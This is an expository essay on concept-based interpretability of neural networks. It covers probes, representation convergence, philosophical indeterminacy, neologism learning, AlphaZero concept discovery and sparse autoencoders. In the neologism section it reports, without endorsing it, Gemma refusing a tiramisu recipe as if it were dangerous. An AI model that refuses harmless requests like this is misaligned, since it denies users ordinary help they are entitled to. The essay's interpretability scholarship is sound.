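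McGrath and colleagues caution that a high score is "only a proxy of concept encoding", because the network may contain something that merely accompanies the human concept. Testing on new positions shows that the correlation holds more widely, but a reliable correlate would pass this test too. Chess concepts are also hard to separate by changing the position. If a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check" can't vary independently. There is also no value of r² above which a concept is definitely present.

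Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Stockfish's measure of threats combines the threats on the board with an estimate of how much each is worth. A probe might predict this measure poorly because the network doesn't represent the threats or because it weights them differently. The probes did better on specific threats, such as whether the opponent's queen could be captured, so the second explanation is more likely.

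### Why models might share human categories

AlphaZero developed something like human chess concepts without training on any human games. One explanation is that these concepts are useful for playing chess, so any strong player will tend to acquire them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extend this idea beyond chess, suggesting that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

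Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also work out an idealized case. Consider a network that learns to tell pairs of observations made close together in time from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b (the dot product of their activations) becomes, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

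PMI(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

Suppose leashes make up 1% of all observations but 20% of those made near a dog. The PMI of leash and dog is log(0.20/0.01) = log 20, or about 3. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, leashes accompany dogs equally often in both, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences will assign the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues admit that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

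To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues measured whether two networks agree on which inputs are close to each other. For each input, they found the ten nearest others in each network's activations and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. The score is the average of these shares, so it is 1 if the lists always match. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, but the highest score was only 0.16. The researchers leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

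This view appeals to an analyst with an example set because people have learned from the same world as the model. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks' activations resemble brain activity and that models' measures of image similarity match people's judgments. If so, human categories are a sensible first guess about what a capable model has learned. They also mention another possible explanation for the resemblance: researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people.

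### Evidence on convergence from 2025 and 2026

The most impressive support comes from converting one model's embeddings into another's, where an embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to do this without showing it the two models' embeddings of the same text. The program had to produce embeddings that resembled the second model's and that returned to the originals when converted back. Across five models, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the converted one in 82% to 100% of cases. This would hardly be possible if the models organized texts in unrelated ways. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the results ranged from 1% for one pair of models to 100% for another.

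*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that the representations in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins grew more alike as the models improved. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to.

Critics have mostly disputed how much the models share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more chance similarity, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures and counted only similarity above what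 the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between language model quality and a measure based on the overall arrangement of the inputs then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

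Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. They repeated the comparison between a vision model and a language model with many more pictures and captions. The share of common neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the other cars. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. Both models group the cars together but arrange them differently within the group. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement remained stable.

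These results conflict less than they seem to. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer to a picture than ten out of 1,024, so the larger collection is a stricter test. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend, because it applies to the best match over all layers. When they compared models at a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected measure of overall arrangement still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge on more than neighbourhoods.

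*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It measured how similar language models are to one another before and after training, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their common design, and high similarity alone is poor evidence that they have learned the same thing about the world.

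Some philosophical replies accept the convergence but reject the Platonic reading. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics concerns only relations among representations and how often observations occur together. The LessWrong post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* suggests that models converge on the statistics of the world at a human scale. An analyst who uses human concepts as a first guess could accept both points, since people formed their concepts at that scale too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that is harder for that analyst to accept, that similar structures don't establish what either model represents. Two models might both group pictures of cars together because both respond to roads.

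The agreement on coarse categories matters most for example sets. The convergence results give some support to an analyst who looks for "car" in a vision model, but much less to one who looks for a finer category, such as "car seen from the left".

### What the view claims and what would count against it

The view doesn't require a model to have every human concept. Kim and colleagues say that a translation will "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts", and McGrath and colleagues' probes had almost no success at any layer for a few chess concepts. The view also doesn't require the match to be exact, or human concepts to cover everything in the model. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes chess concepts that even grandmasters had to learn from the program.

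Several findings would count against the claim that a particular CAV represents the model's own category. A probe might do as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, in which case the model's learning would not explain the probe's success. Two reasonable example sets for the same word might give CAVs that classify new inputs differently. The probe might track a spurious correlate instead of the concept on inputs where the two differ, as the truth probes did with negated statements. Or intervening along the CAV might not change the model's behaviour. These failures would undermine the view as a whole only if they were common even for well-chosen concepts.

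The convergence argument would also be weaker if human concepts became harder to find as models improved. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, believe they have seen something like this in a language-style model that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. It also fell by 1 to 12 percentage points when probes trained on ordinary chess classified positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in random places. The researchers conclude that the model relies on memorized patterns and that its deeper layers move away from human thinking.

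But a decline from early to late layers is different from a decline as models get better. In AlphaZero, too, some concepts were easier to read from early layers than from late ones, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The chess model also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so the lower accuracy there may reflect what it failed to learn. And many human concepts became easier to find as AlphaZero trained. Better evidence against the view would be a series of increasingly strong chess models in which the same concepts became harder to read at every layer.

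## The view that example sets impose the analyst's categories

Räz accepts that a network can develop concepts missing from its training labels. A network that learns to recognize hangars and airfields, for instance, may develop something like the concept of an aeroplane, because aeroplanes are a clue to both. He objects to an analyst then saying which concept the network has.

For Räz, a network needs only certain abilities to have a concept, not a mind or consciousness. It has the extension of "cat" if its activations distinguish cats from other things. It also has some of the meaning if it represents what follows from being a cat, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. People who collect pictures of cats rely on this kind of knowledge, but TCAV receives only the pictures. Räz therefore concludes that the method can't reliably show which meaning the network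 has.

Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that if basketballs are the only orange things in an analyst's pictures, the vector the analyst calls "basketball" may represent orange. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that high accuracy wouldn't rule this out.

Räz adds that the boundaries of a concept depend on the other concepts around it. Languages with fewer colour words divide colours more coarsely, and a change in the number of words tends to move all the boundaries. Thirty pictures of blue things would therefore fit both the English word "blue" and a broader category that includes green. A network might also divide things more coarsely or more finely than the analyst's language, and examples from the middle of a category can't show where it ends.

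### Quine's rabbit and van Fraassen's bad lot

Räz connects the problem to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist lives among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so further pointing doesn't show which one the word means. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of reference.

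Räz applies the idea to network dissection, David Bau and colleagues' method for finding concepts in single units of image networks. The method finds the region of a picture that activates a unit most strongly and compares it with regions labelled "aeroplane", "grass" and so on. But the same region can be described in many ways, such as "aeroplane" or "shiny tube with bars".

The change of example matters. More pictures could show whether a unit responds to aeroplanes or to shiny tubes with bars, because some shiny tubes with bars aren't aeroplanes and some aeroplanes are matt. More pictures would do little to separate aeroplanes from tubes with wings, since almost every aeroplane is a tube with wings and vice versa. Only the earlier example, the tube with wings, comes close to Quine's rabbit. More pictures can clear up most of the confusions that trouble analysts, such as "basketball" and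 "orange".

Räz's other argument comes from Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science. Scientists accept the best hypothesis they have thought of, but if all their hypotheses are false, the best of this "bad lot" is false too. Network dissection has the same weakness because it picks a label from a fixed list, and the best label on the list can still describe a unit badly. The measure of fit is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. Freiesleben notes that Bau and colleagues accepted a label at a value of just 0.04, and that even their best examples reached only about 0.30. They linked up to 37 units of one network to "airplane".

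TCAV has no fixed list of concepts, since an analyst can always collect another example set. But each probe tests for something the analyst specified in advance, as Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For example, the prominence of "arms" in the dumbbell experiment depended on which other concepts Kim and colleagues tried.

### Goodman on similarity

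Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that likeness alone can't determine which things belong together. On this view, thirty pictures of stripes don't form a group just because they are alike. Suppose a property is just a class of things, so that two things share a property if they belong to the same class. In a universe of n things, any two then share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out of a class that contains both.

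In a universe that contains only a zebra, a striped shirt, a dotted shirt and a lemon, the zebra and the striped shirt share four classes: the pair alone, the pair with the dotted shirt, the pair with the lemon, and all four things. The zebra and the lemon also share four. Likewise, among 1,000 pictures, any 30 share 2⁹⁷⁰ classes, whether they all show stripes or were drawn at random.

Most of these classes are arbitrary. One could exclude them by counting only the properties that matter, but Goodman replies that what matters depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about where it is going. An analyst who puts thirty pictures in a folder has a particular similarity in mind, but the pictures alone don't specify which one.

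More examples of the same kind don't necessarily help. Goodman's best-known illustration is the invented word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Goodman's Aesthetics*. A thing is grue if it is observed before some time t and is green, or if it is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after t. Similarly, if all thirty of the analyst's pictures are photographs, they fit "striped" but also "striped in photographs and dotted in drawings". The second category is absurd, but the analyst would need drawings to rule it out.

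In reply to Goodman's arithmetic, defenders of probes can argue that a linear probe succeeds on new pictures only if the network already separates them in some respect. But the analyst still has to work out what that respect is.

### Four categories for the same thirty pictures

Suppose the thirty pictures all show cloth with bold, evenly spaced stripes. They fit at least four categories: striped things, repeating patterns, things with strong contrast, and cloth. Two more pictures are enough to tell these apart:

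| Category | Wallpaper with faint, even stripes | Pale shirt with a grid of slightly paler dots |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | yes | no |
| Repeating pattern | yes | yes |
| Strong contrast | no | no |
| Cloth | no | yes |

Each of the four categories implies a different pair of results for the two pictures. The analyst can run both pictures through the network and see which side of the probe's boundary each one falls on. If the wallpaper falls on the positive side and the shirt on the negative side, only "striped" fits.

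But the four attributes can also combine. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), which turns Quine's problem into a test for image recognition, treats a concept as any non-empty set of attributes. Four attributes give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 such sets, including "striped cloth". The wallpaper result rules out the 12 that require cloth or strong contrast, and the shirt result rules out "repeating pattern" on its own. That leaves "striped" and "striped in a repeating pattern". A barcode, which has stripes of uneven width, would distinguish between these two. Ten attributes would give 1,023 sets, and the analyst may not have thought of the attribute that matters. A real probe can also mix attributes, so that strong contrast makes up for missing stripes.

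A program can pass the test in *What Makes a Gavagai?* without identifying the concept, because it only has to decide whether a new picture belongs. It can do this whenever the picture fits all the remaining candidate concepts or none of them. For example, every evenly striped shirt fits both "striped" and "striped in a repeating pattern". This is enough for an analyst who only wants to sort shirts, but one who says that the network has the concept of stripes is also making a claim about barcodes, whose stripes don't form a repeating pattern.

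### Functional concept proxies

A boundary in the right place may still not amount to a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A functional concept proxy is a structure that plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in some set T, but not in at least one task outside T. Boge compares it to a person who stands in for a colleague in a company decision but doesn't take over the rest of the colleague's job.

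Boge argues that real concepts combine with other concepts and can gain new connections. Students who start a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", but by the end they connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that networks form such connections, and his main evidence is a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues found units in it that corresponded to trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. These units did what a concept of a tree would do, but other units produced flaws such as greyish-violet smudges. Nobody who knew what a bedroom was would learn to associate beds with smudges, so Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

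A proxy can be very precise within its own tasks. SciNet, a network that physicists trained to predict the motion of a pendulum, had three units in its narrowest layer. One unit's activation followed the pendulum's damping constant, another's followed its spring constant, and the third barely responded to anything. An analyst would naturally label the first two units with these textbook terms. Boge accepts that they function as those concepts in this task, but still regards them as proxies because the links to other physical concepts are probably missing.

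Boge finds it contrived to object that such networks do have concepts, only alien ones, because changes that people can hardly see may completely change a network's answer. If a fugitive got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, nobody would explain this by saying the officer had alien concepts.

Still, mistakes are weak evidence that a concept is missing. People make them too, like the woman who took a vine for a snake, although she would correct herself after a closer look. Boge's definition is also very permissive. He thinks an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though one its designers put there. His evidence comes mostly from 2010s networks that handled one kind of input. He expected that networks with several kinds of input could make it much easier to defend the claim that networks have real concepts, and such networks are now common.

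If an analyst's examples all come from inside T, a concept and a proxy will give the same results. In the case of the truth probes, the problem appeared only with negated statements.

### Interpretability for a particular person

If a person always supplies the label, a definition of interpretability could mention that person. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific human. For example, an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial" may suit a doctor perfectly but be incomprehensible to the patient.

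They ask what it would take for this person to give names to the machine's internal variables. Imagine a panel with a knob for each of the person's concepts, such as the colour, shape and size of an object in a picture, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the "size" knob and watches. If one variable responds, and it doesn't respond to any other knob, the person can call it "size". Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned if this works for all the variables that the person should be able to understand. In simplified form, each such variable m has to satisfy

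m = μ(g, noise)

where g is the value of a single human concept. The average of m must also rise steadily, or fall steadily, as g increases. Without this second condition, m could depend on size alone but jump up and down as the object grew, and the person would never learn to read it.

Correct labels don't guarantee alignment. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learned from pictures of small shapes, all centred and all correctly labelled for shape and size. When shapes later appeared near either of two opposite corners, the network's variables for shape and size also carried some information about which corner was closer.

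Marconato and colleagues also estimate how many labelled examples an analyst might need to translate a network's activations into human concepts without losing information. For ℓ yes-or-no concepts, the number can be as high as 2^ℓ if the network isn't aligned with the analyst, which is 1,024 for ten concepts and more than a million for twenty. If the network is aligned, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because it is enough to vary each concept once. Example sets therefore work best on networks whose categories already match the analyst's.

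An explanation is aligned if its words mean what the reader takes them to mean, and faithful if it accurately describes the network's activations. Careful examples can ensure that "striped" means what the analyst means by it, but not that the network's activations are organized around stripes. Räz's argument gives us reason to worry about explanations that are aligned but unfaithful, because they will seem clear to the people who read them.

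### Does the argument prove too much?

Children learn words from finitely many examples too. Every bird that a child has heard someone call "bird" also fits "bird or submarine", but children come to use the word much as adults do. If a finite set of examples made it impossible to know a network's category, it would also be impossible to know what other people mean. Quine accepted much of this conclusion, but Boge does not, and explicitly sets aside general scepticism about meaning.

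Children tend to group things as their teachers do, but networks may not. Freiesleben reports that Quine himself believed people have an innate capacity to judge similarity. If a child and a parent both tend to group whole animals together, the child won't consider most of the alternative meanings. Freiesleben notes that image networks are more likely to rely on complex textures than on shape, so a network might recognize sweaters by a texture that people don't use. The evidence that models converge on coarse neighbourhoods suggests that they group things partly as we do, but it gives less support to the idea that they share our finer categories.

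Children also get corrected. A child who calls a bat a bird will hear that it isn't one, which gives the child a new example where their category differs from the adult's. These corrections can continue for years. An analyst usually collects one set of pictures and stops, but could keep looking for pictures that the probe classifies unexpectedly.

Even then, some indeterminacy may remain, as it does between people. Marconato and colleagues point out that people can often communicate without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and that approximate alignment is therefore enough. The argument from finite examples shows that an example set is poor evidence on its own, especially if all the examples are alike in ways the analyst hasn't considered. It doesn't prove that networks lack human categories, or that nobody could find them.

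### Räz's remedies

Räz draws a moderate conclusion, granting that TCAV overcomes the indeterminacy of reference "to some extent", because analysts can choose their own examples and can in principle use any number and variety of them. In practice there are limits, and Sharkey and colleagues list the need for carefully chosen data as one of the two main challenges for probing.

Räz first suggests combining methods. Population biologists use robustness analysis, checking whether several imperfect but independent models lead to the same prediction. An analyst could similarly look for a concept with both TCAV and feature visualization, which generates a picture that activates part of a network as strongly as possible. Räz considers the two methods independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence, though he doesn't think it could ever confirm a concept absolutely.

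The two methods fail for different technical reasons, so agreement between them would make it less likely that a result is an artefact of either. But they are less independent in naming the concept, because a person has to say what the generated picture shows. Freiesleben warns that people are biased towards finding familiar concepts in such pictures. If a unit responds to shiny tubes with bars, an analyst who collected photographs of aeroplanes may well see an aeroplane in the generated picture too.

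Räz also recommends synthetic data, in which the makers label the parts and textures of each object as well as its class. Analysts could then test TCAV on cases where they know which features were present, and produce pictures that are hard to find, such as faint stripes without cloth. Physicists already do something similar with simulations, which let them check whether a network's predictions conserve energy. Räz thinks the main difficulty is finding a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts. Someone has to decide which features get labels, and might label stripes but not evenly spaced edges, when a network may respond to the edges.

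## The view that models have categories of their own that people must discover and name

A network may respond to patterns of edges that nobody has labelled, and Räz is therefore careful about what an analyst can claim. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) instead proposes coining new words for the network's own categories. Been Kim also led the work on TCAV, which gives every vector a familiar name such as "striped".

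They picture two overlapping sets, H for the concepts people have and M for the machine's. Most research looks for concepts in the overlap. Their example of a concept outside H is whatever lay behind the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top human players would hardly have considered the move, AlphaGo won the game, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. They also expect the human and machine versions of most concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. They take this as a premise and support it with examples more than evidence.

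One example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. The name isn't bad, but it invites confirmation bias, because an analyst who hopes to find sentiment will notice the texts that fit and may stop looking. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call the unit's concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways we haven't yet found. This is only a mild remedy, since the new name still contains the word "sentiment".

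They also think that using words keeps an explanation at a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because the word would never apply again, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. A good word for a machine concept would give less detail than a list of all the activations but more than a record of the model's outputs.

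### Teaching a model a new word

A language model converts each word into an embedding before its first layer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word to the model and train only that word's embedding. Each training example is a prompt that contains the new word, with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to give the preferred answers. If a user leaves the word out, the model behaves exactly as before.

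Two of their three demonstrations taught a human concept to Gemma, an open model from Google. The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. In the test, Gemma never produced the requested length without the new word, and did so much more often with it. The second word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses gave it about a 20% chance of hitting a number chosen at random. Guessing at random gives a 69% chance after ten tries. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied far more.

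The third word, good_M, was meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the best and worst answers became the training pair. The word therefore stands for whatever Gemma scores highly. Asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not good_M", it refused and treated tiramisu as dangerous. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so this answer fits the word's meaning, although the training had never combined the word with "not". The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

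In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for the model Gemma. The words stood for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and each was trained on 2,100 examples. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. The researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word or list synonyms, and tested whether replacing the word with that reply in the prompt had the same effect.

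One of the synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". This makes little sense to an English speaker, but the request "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are good evidence that an English word can have effects inside a model that its ordinary meaning doesn't predict.

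Synonyms generally did less well, and the most common one closed only 25% of the gap on average. Some synonyms may also reflect the embedding's starting point more than its training. For example, the embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

These new words have the same problem as example sets, because pairs of answers define them. If the short answers in the training data are also blunter than the long ones, the word for short answers may come to mean "blunt". In most of the experiments, people had also chosen the concept beforehand. An exception was a word for something no ordinary word covers: answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word in the prompt, and 28% of the time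 with five examples instead.

### Would bigger models or longer descriptions be enough?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect human and machine concepts to diverge once machines outperform people, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do. This contradicts one objection to new words, which is that the two sets of concepts will merge as models grow. They also point to prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes a model's answer, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Research on convergence found agreement mainly on coarse groupings, so it doesn't rule out finer categories that only a machine has.

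Another objection is that existing words can describe anything, if necessary at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible but think it would stifle communication. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house at every mention, and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The later experiments partly support the objection. Gemma's own descriptions, which another model condensed into a paragraph of plain English, closed 83% of the gap, not much less than the new words did. But English speakers could already describe all seven concepts, so this was an easy test for plain English.

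New words also have a drawback, because models perform poorly on words they haven't learned. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word in a sentence with a near-synonym that people had recently coined almost halved the quality of machine translation.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

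A harder test needs a concept that nobody could describe beforehand. People can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts missing from human play.

In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a vector v, in the activations of one layer, that could account for the preference. If z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves along the preferred and the rejected line, then v has to satisfy

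v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) for every t

The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the method picks one with a small sum of absolute weights, which leaves most weights at zero. The positive and negative examples come from AlphaZero's own choices, but people decided which positions to use. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, disagreed about the best move, hoping to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late.

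Most of the vectors were useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, they collected further positions that met the same conditions. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. With the vectors that passed, the student improved much faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

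The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produce, and again from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns did better, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 would survive both filters. "Novel" here means that a sample of human games represents the concept poorly, so a grandmaster could know a "novel" idea but rarely have the chance to play it.

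Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each. For each concept, they solved four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
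| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small. The changes on the 13 concepts are whole numbers that add up to 11, so with eight gains and two losses their standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence of an improvement.

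It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues admit that the grandmasters may simply have begun to look for stranger moves, but think that players of this strength do so anyway. The study compared the student network with a copy trained on random positions, but it had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn is now on h6, which makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to d2 to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use tactical threats for long-term aims, but concede that it may not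 be clear exactly what the two have in common.

Like Quine's linguist, the grandmasters had a handful of examples and no translation. They learned something that helped with new puzzles, but it may not have been the concept that v represents. Nobody named the concept. Schut and colleagues expect any description in ordinary language to make a new concept sound like an old one.

### Discovery without an analyst's examples

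The AlphaZero method relies on a search through possible moves, which image classifiers don't have. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani, Kim and two colleagues introduced ACE, a method that finds its own example sets in pictures. ACE cuts pictures into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations, as Kumar and Ahuja describe in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. One group from pictures of cars might show tyres and another headlights. Later methods break the activations themselves into parts. McGrath and colleagues used one of these methods on AlphaZero, alongside their probes, and found several factors that people could interpret.

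The best-known method of this kind for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that an analyst trains to copy another network's activations. Its first half turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of numbers f₁ to fₖ, called features, most of which are zero for any one input. Its second half has a dictionary with one direction d for each feature, and adds them up to rebuild the activations:

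x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

In the standard version, training reduces the copying error plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ), which keeps the number of active features low. No one has to think of a concept in advance. Researchers hope each direction in the finished dictionary corresponds to something the network itself distinguishes.

But the penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. For example, if a layer has one unit that responds to red things and another that responds to round things, a picture of a tomato might give the activations (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds them from two features with values 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary that also contains (0.6, 0.8) needs only one feature with the value 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If tomatoes are common in the data, the autoencoder will tend to learn a "tomato" feature, even though the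 layer represents red and round separately. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so reconstruction accuracy can't show which one matches the network.

A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists instability across seeds as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders. A seed fixes the random numbers from which the autoencoder's training starts. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, it is doubtful that the feature is one of the network's own categories, because the network itself hasn't changed. The survey also lists duplicate features and features that split. When "dog" in a small dictionary becomes several breeds in a larger one, the analyst's choice of dictionary size determines how fine the network's categories appear to be.

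The form of the dictionary also matters. A sparse autoencoder of this kind gives each feature one direction and a strength that can't be negative. Hue runs in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so a single direction can't represent it. Two of the methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested require non-negative activations, so they could not be used on a vision transformer. Two others let a concept take up several dimensions. On an object classifier, these explained more of the network with the same number of concepts than all the single-direction methods except the sparse autoencoder.

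Kumar and Ahuja mainly asked whether discovered concepts account for a network's outputs. To test this, they multiply the strength of each concept in a picture by the importance that the explanation gives it, then add up the results to predict the score of every class. They compare the predicted class probabilities with the network's actual ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Explanations had received perfect marks on an earlier test even after Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importances with random numbers.

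With five concepts per class, none of the seven methods was faithful on the object classifier. The sparse autoencoder came closest, with an error of 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. One of them, ICE, predicted the network's top class 98.9% of the time but still had an error of 0.628, because it got the rest of the probabilities wrong. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's predictions were off by 3.67 years on average. These results concern only the last layer, where the step from activations to outputs is a simple weighted sum. Explanations of earlier layers must account for more computation, so there is no reason to expect them to do better.

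### Naming what a method finds

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features without names. To name feature 4,017, an analyst or a language model usually examines the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. These inputs are also an example set, but the network's response selects them, so the analyst no longer has to guess the concept first. The analyst still has to infer the concept from the examples, however. If the strongest inputs are all photographs of aeroplanes, the feature may still respond to shiny tubes with bars rather than to aeroplanes.

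The inputs that activate a unit most strongly can also mislead, just as typical vehicles make vehicles in general seem more alike than they are. A name that fits the twenty strongest inputs may be wrong for the weaker ones, which are usually far more numerous. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a unit in a language model that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. An analyst who saw only the Colorado examples would have no reason to doubt the name "Colorado".

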